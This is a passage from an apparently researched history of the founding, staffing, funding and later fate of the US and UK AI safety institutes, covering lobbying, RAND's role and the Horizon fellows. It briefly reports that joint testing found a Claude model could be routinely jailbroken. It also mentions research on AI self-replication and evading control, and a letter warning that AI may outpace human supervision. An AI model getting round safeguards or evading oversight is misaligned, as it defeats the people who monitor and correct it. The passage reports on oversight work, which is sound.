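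In the same speech she welcomed more than $200 million that ten foundations had committed to AI in the public interest, including protections for workers and against discrimination. The ten included the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, but not Open Philanthropy. In July, Harris had met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups to discuss AI. Such groups were largely absent from the British Taskforce. If any outsiders influenced the American institute's remit on discrimination and privacy, they were probably these groups and the academics who worked with them, though the evidence for this is also circumstantial.

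### Why NIST, and with what powers

Raimondo said she chose NIST for its long experience in developing standards. NIST was also a practical choice because it had spent years on its risk management framework, had tested face-recognition systems from many companies, and had just received most of the order's technical tasks. Putting the institute inside an existing agency meant that the administration did not have to wait for Congress to create a new one.

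The drawback was that the institute, like NIST, would have no regulatory power. The order's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and they gave power to the Secretary of Commerce, not NIST. Still, NIST's guidance would determine which test results companies had to report, so the institute could have some influence on what the government learned. But reading a company's account of its own tests is a much weaker check than examining the model.

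The administration also announced no money for the institute, whereas the British Taskforce had begun with £100 million. NIST had asked for only $5 million more for AI in its budget request for the 2024 fiscal year, which predated the decision to create the institute.

### American proposals in 2023

The proposal that most resembled the eventual institute came from the AI company Anthropic. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published on 20 April 2023, the company urged Congress to increase funding for NIST's work on AI. It said NIST was the "natural place" to measure AI systems because the agency had been building measurement infrastructure for more than a century. Anthropic called the idea "shovel ready" and presented it as simpler than the other plans then under discussion, including new regulators and a pause in development.

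In the accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), Anthropic asked for $15 million and 22 posts more than in the 2023 fiscal year, which would have doubled NIST's AI staff. NIST could use the money to build a central testbed for large language models, similar to its face recognition tests. Developers could voluntarily use the testbed to find dangers before releasing a product and to compare their systems with the best available. Anthropic wanted NIST to provide testing as well as standards, through a bigger NIST programme rather than a new institute.

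Two months later, Anthropic asked for more in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to another agency of the Department of Commerce. It wanted the government to require outside red-teaming of advanced models before their release. NIST could do the red-teaming centrally, or independent researchers could do it if given access to the models. Anthropic warned that almost everyone with the necessary skills worked at AI companies, so the government would need to develop good outside testers first. It also proposed that developers confidentially register large training runs with their governments before starting them.

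That last proposal is quite close to the order's rule on reporting training plans, and Anthropic had sent it to the right department. But the idea was common by then. Clark and Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, had raised it in 2021. Anthropic, which wanted a voluntary testing scheme, cited their paper in a memo to Congress when it argued that the government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind. Clark was at Anthropic by then and could easily have brought the argument there.

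Several American outsiders wanted licences for building advanced AI. Jeff Alstott, a senior researcher at RAND, wrote a plan in April for rules that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, recommended licensing to a committee of the House of Representatives. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported licensing. Clark opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". A licensing authority would probably have needed somebody to test models, but these proposals were mainly about who could build them. In their July paper, Anderljung and colleagues came closer to the idea of the institute by calling for outside experts to examine models before release.

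The White House and the Department of Commerce credited none of these proposals when they announced the institute, and no known document links any of them to the decision. Anthropic's proposal most closely matches the institute's location and method. But NIST was such an obvious place for this work that the administration could easily have chosen it without reading Anthropic's memo. The memo was also addressed to the congressional committees that set budgets, and Congress did not create the institute.

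### RAND's part in drafting the order

RAND's role is the best-documented case of outside influence on American policy that autumn. The main account is Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article. In the newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a colleague interviewed Bordelon about his finding that RAND staff had influenced parts of the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the leading Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), relied on the same article in a letter to Matheny. The newsletter and the letter therefore don't independently confirm the finding.

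Cruz's letter gives the most detail. Citing Politico, he wrote that days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped draft it. He also wrote that Alstott and others at RAND had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which contains NIST's tasks and the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

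The two sides agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much. The Daily Beast, which said RAND had heavily shaped the order, had to correct its account of RAND's role. Without the drafts, it's impossible to tell whether the White House copied whole passages or took a few ideas and rewrote them.

Cruz argued that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September. He had a strong political reason to find outside influence, because he saw the order as part of a government plan to censor Americans. Even so, if Alstott was already sending drafts to the White House, his testimony and the order would naturally match. Alstott and Matheny had also both publicly promoted requiring companies to get a licence to build their most powerful models, but Section 4 only required companies to report on them.

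The part about money is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity research. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny could spend all three gifts at his discretion. He divided the October money among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a research fund on emerging technology and security, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

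Bordelon documented the grants and the drafting, and he obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees objected to the organization's work on AI. Some of them feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas, an interpretation Bordelon broadly shared. He told Schreckinger that RAND was one piece of "a broader machine" that effective altruists were building in Washington, and that the amount of money involved made critics reluctant to speak publicly. He also said that the grants usually came with few conditions beyond a subject to study, and that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in the danger.

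Before the order came out, RAND responded that strict rules kept funders from influencing its conclusions. But as with Krueger's grants, a donor could still have paid for more work by people it already agreed with, and that seems more likely here. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining RAND, so the White House already knew them, and Open Philanthropy probably did not have to persuade them. The grants may have given them more staff and time for this work, but there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy bought the drafts.

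Matheny also had a connection to Anthropic, a company the order covered. In September he had become one of the five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said that it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial interest. He was still an outsider by the definition used here, but he had some responsibility for a frontier developer.

Neither Schreckinger's interview nor Cruz's letter connects RAND's drafts to the institute. The drafts concerned section 4, and the institute was supposed to carry out NIST's part of that section, so RAND probably influenced some of its early tasks, but that is different from influencing the decision to found it. NIST's later plan for a research partnership with RAND doesn't change this, since the institute already existed on paper.

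### The Horizon fellows

The second reported route was a fellowship programme. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on 13 October that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work temporarily in government.

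Bordelon found fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing AI licences. Current and former fellows also worked for two congressional committees and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

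These placements are well documented, partly on Horizon's own website, but there is less evidence of what the fellows achieved. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He pointed to a page where Open Philanthropy said fellows would help to draft legislation, and to photographs of two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI. This makes it likely that fellows had some influence, but it doesn't show that they wrote any particular line or changed any particular decision.

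Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on computer chips and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

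Critics thought the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes beyond the evidence, since the fellows' pay came from a donor with close ties to AI companies, not from the companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Muehlhauser had also recommended the October gift to RAND.

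Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, choose people for their views on long-term risk or send them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He added that financial interests did not motivate its funders or grantees. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work.

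An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document makes the claim about recruitment less convincing. Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. So the programme probably attracted people already concerned about catastrophic risk, even if nobody made this a condition of entry.

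The fellowships are much better evidence of outside influence on Congress than on the institute's founding. Bordelon reported no fellows in the White House, the Department of Commerce or NIST, where one would expect the decision to have been made. His article also came out more than two weeks before the order, so he could not have examined the fellows' effect on the institute. A fellow in another department might have commented on a draft of the order, but he reported no instance of this.

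Zwetsloot plausibly attributed the programme's success to government offices' lack of permanent staff who understood the technology. He said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

### White House staff, company pledges and the British example

The administration had been working on AI before the public warnings of 2023. It published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and NIST released its risk management framework in January 2023. On 4 May, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Given this work, NIST would probably have received some of its tasks even without RAND, Anthropic or anyone at Open Philanthropy.

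Mark Latonero, for example, continued that work from one project to the next. He had worked on the risk management framework at NIST, so he did not need a think tank to tell him that the agency could measure AI. He then helped lead work on the order at the White House science office. In April 2024 he joined the institute's leadership, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

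But some White House staff had come from the same circles as the outside researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on documents obtained by a conservative news outlet, that Matheny, while working at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

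The documents concern his hiring, not the institute, and the policy most closely associated with him was restricting chip exports to China. Still, they make it hard to treat "the White House" and "outside researchers" as fully separate explanations, because an academic who becomes an official brings his earlier ideas and acquaintances with him.

Voluntary commitments from AI companies also helped lead to the institute. In May, Harris met the heads of leading AI companies, and in July, Biden announced commitments on safety and security that Raimondo had helped obtain. Fifteen companies eventually made such commitments, which included reporting weaknesses in their models and protecting the models from theft. Harris called these "an initial step" and said that some technology companies put profit before safety when nobody regulates them. The commitments gave the government a reason to want its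 own way of judging what the companies did. Raimondo was also already dealing with the companies whose cooperation a non-regulatory agency would need. But the commitments do not explain why the administration waited until November to announce an institute.

The British summit explains the date much better. Sunak announced his institute on 26 October. The White House announced the same day, in its *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023), that Harris would give a major speech on AI in London on 1 November. American officials must therefore have planned the speech before they could react to Sunak's announcement, though they could have added the institute to it later. They gave the new institute almost the same name as the British one, announced it at the British summit, and promised that the two would work together.

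No published document says that the United States was trying to match Britain, and the two governments may have discussed their plans well before either announced anything. But Harris said she wanted American policy to be a model for other countries, which would have been awkward if she had arrived at Sunak's summit with nothing comparable to his institute. Most likely, NIST would have received new work on AI anyway, and the summit led the administration to set up an institute for that work when it did. If so, the outsiders who helped persuade Sunak to focus on safety also had some indirect influence on the American decision, whether or not they lobbied anyone in Washington.

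## Staffing and funding the US institute, December 2023 to January 2025

In November 2023 the US institute had a name and a place within NIST, but no director, staff or budget of its own. Over the next fourteen months, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose most of its leaders from inside the government, and Congress gave it no more than $10 million. Paul Christiano, a member of the AI safety community, took charge of testing frontier models. Other members of that community joined AI companies in asking Congress for more money and a law making the institute permanent, but Congress had provided neither by the time Joe Biden left office.

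### The House letter on RAND

The institute's first dispute over outside researchers began before it had hired anyone. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* gives the fullest account. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, said NIST officials told committee staff on 2 November 2023 that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. She said lawmakers grew more worried when NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

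On 14 December, Lucas and five colleagues wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The six were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats and included Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat. They asked NIST to award the money openly and to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

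The lawmakers also criticised AI safety research. They called its findings "often self-referential" and said researchers did too little to revise them after experts criticised them. They added that people in the field disagreed about its scope and basic definitions, and that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop.

NIST's history helps explain the complaint. When the agency tested face-recognition systems, it could count each system's mistakes because any two photographs either showed the same person or did not. Nobody had a comparable set of correct answers for whether a model could escape human control.

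The lawmakers did not name the two groups. Politico reported that one was RAND, citing an anonymous AI researcher and an anonymous policy specialist at a large technology company. The letter's footnotes give this some support, because the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. If Politico was right, RAND stood to earn money without competing for it from an executive order it had helped draft.

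A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was exploring "a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". This is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account of the November briefing, unless the plan had changed or had never been firm. RAND did not answer Politico's questions. NIST never publicly announced a grant to RAND for this work, so the lawmakers may well have stopped it. The published record does not show when or why NIST dropped the idea.

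NIST consulted more openly after the letter. On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. WIRED, in a report reprinted by AIPressRoom, could not tell whether the letter prompted this request.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had recently started working for the British Taskforce, sympathised with the lawmakers. She told Politico that people were presenting "ideological and political perspectives" in scientific language to decide what AI governance should measure. She had spent years testing AI systems herself, so she objected to who chose the tests and how, rather than to testing itself.

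### The seven leaders

On 7 February 2024 NIST announced that Raimondo had named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Raimondo added five more leaders on 16 April.

| Leader | Post at the institute | Came from | Kind of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | National Economic Council | White House |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST, as its chief AI adviser | NIST |
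| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | AI safety non-profit |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California | University |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration | Department of Commerce |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University | University |
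| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House |

Four of the seven came from government: two from the White House, one from NIST and one from elsewhere in the Department of Commerce. Two came from universities, one from an AI safety non-profit and none directly from a frontier developer. In Britain, by contrast, four of the six staff Ian Hogarth named had been outsiders.

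Kelly had helped run the administration's policy on finance and technology. The Department of Commerce called her a "driving force" behind Biden's order, especially its measures on competition, privacy, workers and consumers, according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO*. Her background was therefore closer to Harris's broad idea of AI safety than to the extinction statement. She said her first priority would be the tasks Biden had given NIST.

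Tabassi had led the development of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Her new job covered the institute's main technical programmes, including evaluations of large language models. Chowdhury told VentureBeat in February that Tabassi was "one of the most level-headed people I know". Chowdhury also approved of putting the institute inside NIST, whose permanent, non-partisan staff she described as "sort of the adults in the room".

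Several of the April appointees had experience running public bodies or dealing with people outside them. Campbell had managed internal operations for 300 staff at headquarters and six regional offices. Russell, listed in the table as a university recruit, was a social anthropologist who had spent more than a decade in government, running research programmes for the military and intelligence agencies on subjects such as trust.

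Reich, a political scientist who had written on technology and ethics, took leave from Stanford to lead the institute's contact with civil society groups. Raimondo thus gave one of the institute's seven leaders the job of bringing in views that the British advisory board had mostly lacked, though he was to listen to these groups rather than represent them.

### Christiano's appointment

Christiano's job was the one closest to the institute's central purpose. The Department of Commerce said he would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that could threaten national security, and advise on how to reduce the risks. The department did not mention loss of human control, the danger that ARC Evals was best known for studying, but its phrase "national security concern" was broad enough to include it.

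Few people had better technical qualifications for the job than Christiano. He had a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and, at OpenAI, had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers use their preferences to train it further. The method became a standard way of making chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce dangerous answers. He then founded the organisation whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its release, and he had also advised the British Taskforce.

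His views on AI's dangers made his appointment more contentious. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that people had called him an "AI doomer", a label that came from his remark that the odds of doom were about 50/50. A head of testing with that opinion might look harder for dangers than someone who thought them far-fetched, but he might also read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger, which was roughly what his critics feared.

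On 7 March 2024, nearly six weeks before Raimondo announced the appointment, VentureBeat reported an "internal crisis" at NIST. It said staff and scientists were threatening to resign if Christiano got the job. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that he had been rushed through the hiring process and that staff weren't told until that day.

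VentureBeat's report relied on at least two anonymous people "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave, so the sources could have been describing dozens of people or only themselves. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied to VentureBeat's questions by publication. Some staff quite likely objected, given how different Christiano's work was from NIST's usual measurements, but the report doesn't provide enough evidence to establish a staff revolt. VentureBeat reported no resignations, and nobody has publicly confirmed one over the appointment.

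VentureBeat also reported a claim that Raimondo had made the choice herself. Her later announcement neither confirms nor refutes this, because she formally named all seven leaders and could have been approving someone else's recommendation. If the claim was true, a politician rather than NIST's own scientists gave the AI safety community its most important post at the institute. That would also explain some of the resentment, since NIST staff would have had little say in choosing a colleague who was not a political appointee.

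Christiano's main public defender was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit. He told VentureBeat that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". That was too generous, because Christiano was a computer scientist who knew how to find out what a model could do, but judging a model's advice on nerve agents also takes a chemist. Kaushik made a better argument on X, writing that the order's tight deadlines made quick hiring necessary and that people should welcome it.

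He also said that NIST was entering "uncharted territory" by trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks", and that he understood why its scientists were apprehensive. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove away the agency's best scientists. Locascio, who ran NIST, said in April that she was "very pleased" to welcome all five new leaders, though an agency head would have said so publicly whatever she thought of them.

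The reported objections concerned Christiano's beliefs and the speed of his hiring. His past connection with Anthropic was a more concrete reason for concern. He had been one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and within months the institute would be testing Anthropic's models. VentureBeat's report did not mention that connection.

### What Congress paid for

Biden's order gave NIST new work without any new money, and only Congress could provide it. Chowdhury called the institute an "unfunded mandate".

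On 5 January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked Senate appropriators for $10 million for NIST. They wrote that they understood NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and in testing what models can do, and to fund research partnerships and a joint research centre (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024).

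Young, Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow the previous autumn. A fellow may have worked on the letter, but there is no published account of this, and the three senators were already working on AI legislation and had ample reason of their own to support the institute.

Congress provided the money in March. In *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, the four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding". The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was more exact about the amount, which was a maximum. His statement, published by Senate Democrats, said NIST would receive "up to $10 million". That was less than the $15 million increase Anthropic had sought for NIST's AI work a year earlier.

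Congress cut NIST's overall budget the same year. Locascio told the House Science Committee in May that she had frozen hiring, taken fewer students and junior researchers and reduced some programmes (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). Lucas praised the agency's work on AI but feared its new duties would distract it from its core programmes. Lofgren said decaying buildings were endangering some staff. So NIST's older laboratories were losing people while the institute was recruiting, which may have added to any ill feeling about Christiano.

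For the 2025 fiscal year, NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, not all of it for the institute. In April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups urged Congress to provide the full amount. By the federation's count, more than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed the request. The groups leading the effort included the Center for AI Safety and BSA, a trade association for software companies. When Biden left office, Congress had still not passed a full budget for that year and was temporarily extending the previous year's funding.

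In January 2025 TIME estimated that the British institute's budget was around ten times the American one's. The comparison is between Britain's £100 million (about $127 million) and the $10 million from Congress. But ministers had announced the British sum as initial funding for the Taskforce, whereas the American sum was for a single fiscal year. If Britain had spread its money evenly over two years, the annual gap would have been about six to one. Even then, the British could hire far more people. TIME also described NIST's offices as mouldy.

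### The consortium

Borrowing expertise was a partial answer to the shortage of staff. The day after Harris's speech, NIST (2023) was inviting organisations to join a consortium attached to the institute, with a deadline of 2 December. It wanted members to contribute technical knowledge, models and data, computing infrastructure, or space for visiting researchers and workshops.

By March 2024 the consortium had about 200 members. Fortune (2025) reported that they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta, but not Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla. Universities such as Stanford also joined. VentureBeat put the membership fee at $1,000 a year, so the fees would have raised at most about $200,000 a year.

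The consortium gave companies, academics and campaigners a formal way to advise the institute, and membership was open to far more organisations than the eleven on Hogarth's list of partners in Britain. But joining committed a company to very little. A developer could send an engineer to a workshop on red-teaming and still refuse to let the government examine its next model.

### The testing agreements

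The institute's clearest achievement was signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to get access to their models before release. It signed them nine months after Harris's announcement and six months after Kelly's appointment. TIME reported no such agreement with Google or Meta, although both belonged to the consortium.

The institute soon used its access to test a version of Anthropic's model Claude with its British counterpart. According to TIME, the testers found it better than any model they had tried at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that people could "routinely" get round its safeguards by jailbreaking, or wording requests so that a model does what its developers trained it to refuse.

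Christiano's team was testing AI models for the government, as his non-profit had tested GPT-4, and it faced some of the same limits. The companies had agreed voluntarily and could stop cooperating.

It is also hard to say how much credit Christiano or any other leader deserves. The British institute had more money and had been testing models for longer, so its researchers may have supplied many of the methods for the joint work. Kelly and Raimondo may have done more than Christiano to win the companies' consent. Still, Christiano's job was to turn a promise of access into a competent test, and the US institute needed someone who could do that.

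In October, Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release, according to the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety rules. He also told the institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. British testers had to keep classified material out of their tests, so the American institute might have been able to go further with the agency's help. Biden could assign these duties himself, but he needed Congress to fund them.

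### The campaign for a law

The institute's supporters also wanted Congress to write it into law, so that a later administration could not close it on its own. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, listed two bipartisan bills that would have put the institute into law, S. 4178 in the Senate and H.R. 9497 in the House.

The House bill would have created a "center" to research and evaluate how robust and safe AI systems are. The House Science Committee approved it on 11 September 2024, nine months after its leaders rebuked NIST over the grants. They had evidently objected to how NIST planned to spend the money, not to having such a body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Center for AI Policy and Chowdhury's non-profit, Humane Intelligence, endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

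The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represented technology companies, led the outside campaign. On 29 July they sent congressional leaders a letter with more than 45 signatories, according to ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend (2024). The signatories they listed included Amazon and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigned for tighter control of AI.

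ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) wrote again in October, asking Congress to act before the end of the year. This time the letter had more than 60 signatories, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Amazon, Anthropic and Cisco signed, as did the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. They argued that a law would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role and help the United States keep its influence over technical standards.

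The companies and the safety groups probably had different reasons for signing. A single set of federal tests could save companies from dealing with several sets, while safety groups could hope that the institute would gain better access and perhaps legal powers later. Because both groups made the same request in the same letter, it is impossible to tell which of them lawmakers were listening to.

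This campaign by outsiders to preserve the institute is much better documented than any outside lobbying to create it. But the campaign began after Raimondo and Biden had founded the institute, so it is weak evidence of why they did so.

Neither bill had become law when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Chowdhury had warned eleven months earlier that political polarisation made it "really hard to get any sort of bill through". The November election made the institute's future less certain. In December, Rounds and Heinrich were still publicly defending NIST's work, and groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were still pressing for a law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). But Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND's part in Biden's order, was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

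Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order on which most of the institute's work depended. Fortune reported that in February 2025 most of the institute's staff were still on probation, the trial period at the start of a federal job when the government can most easily dismiss someone.

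## The institutes under new governments, 2024 to 2026

The politicians who founded the two institutes soon lost power. Labour defeated Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. No law protected either institute, so the new governments could have closed them. Both governments kept their institutes but renamed them and changed some of their tasks.

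The founders' influence on the institutes is easier to judge from the tasks and people the new governments kept or dropped. Survival alone is weak evidence, because AI models became far more capable in these years, which gave any government new reasons to test them.

### Labour keeps Sunak's institute

Keir Starmer's Labour government kept Ian Hogarth as chair and retained the senior technical staff. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2018, five years before either institute existed, he wrote a paper with Paul Christiano, who later led the technical work at the US institute, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. They proposed having AI systems debate each other so that people could judge their answers.

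Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and one of the Taskforce's first recruits, also became Starmer's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she advised on public services, national security and economic growth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine and with the government's "AI Growth Zones". She had become influential across AI policy, though much of that work had little to do with preventing catastrophes.

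Labour ministers were also proud of the institute. In April 2026 it tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The New York Times reported that no other government body outside the United States had access to the model, and that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. A Labour minister had no reason to flatter Sunak, so her statement is fairly good evidence that his institute had become useful to the government.

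The UK institute's access to models still depended on the companies' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) called the institute highly effective but warned that its early access to models was under threat, because no law obliged companies to provide it. It is also unclear how much the companies share. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers were not told how the top models were trained, but by November the institute was claiming "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Either the companies had become more open in those six months, or the institute meant something much narrower than training methods.

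### From "safety" to "security"

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, renamed the institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These examples all involve people misusing AI, so listeners could reasonably have expected the institute to do less work on systems that escape human control, the danger that most worried the AI safety community.

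The institute's later research does not support this. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute's website listed seven examples of its research. Three concern loss of control: whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can oversee systems that do not, and whether a system can do its own AI research, copy itself or evade control. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for self-replication in 2023, before the Taskforce existed. The other four examples are cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, AI's influence on people's views, and society's resilience as AI spreads.

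The seven do not include bias and discrimination, which the founding paper had listed among the harms to test for. The institute offered the seven only as examples, so it may still do some work on bias. But the comparison suggests that the AI safety community's concerns lasted much better than those of the researchers and campaigners who wanted attention for harms from existing systems.

### Burnham moves the institute to the centre

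Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with Narayan as the responsible minister. Hogarth's Taskforce had reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary in 2023, so the move brought the institute back towards its original place in government.

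Its leadership changed in the same year. Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, was interim director in May. Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances. By 22 November the institute named these leaders on its website:

| Leader | Post in November 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Former AI adviser to the Prime Minister; technology investor and founder |
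| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | At the institute since it began; former deputy director |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Leads a laboratory at Oxford University |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | Former research scientist at Google DeepMind |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor |
| Jade Leung | Vice-chair | Former chief technology officer of the institute; earlier at OpenAI |

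The website is not wholly reliable, since it still named the abolished department as the institute's parent, but other evidence supports its most important entries. The Cabinet Office had announced Leung's new post in September, and on 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The website's list does not include Irving, but it is too short to show that he had left.

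Hogarth, Leung and Burnikell had been there from the start, and de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI. Two Labour prime ministers thus kept or brought back people from the circle around Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute. None of the six came to the institute directly from an AI safety non-profit. By 2026, the AI safety community was more visible in the institute's research than in its management.

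Burnham quoted the directors' letter to a parliamentary committee on the day it came out. De Zoete and Burnikell had written that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if development continued as it was, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also thought there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be enough for much more powerful systems.

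When Sunak made a similar argument in October 2023, he read out a statement that an American non-profit had organised, whereas Burnham could rely on his own officials. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government might build a body to measure AI but leave it cut off from decision-makers. Britain seems to have avoided this.

A cyberattack may have moved Burnham more than the letter did. He told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, which had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before. But he did give the institute more to do. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee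 on AI.

### The American institute loses its order and its name

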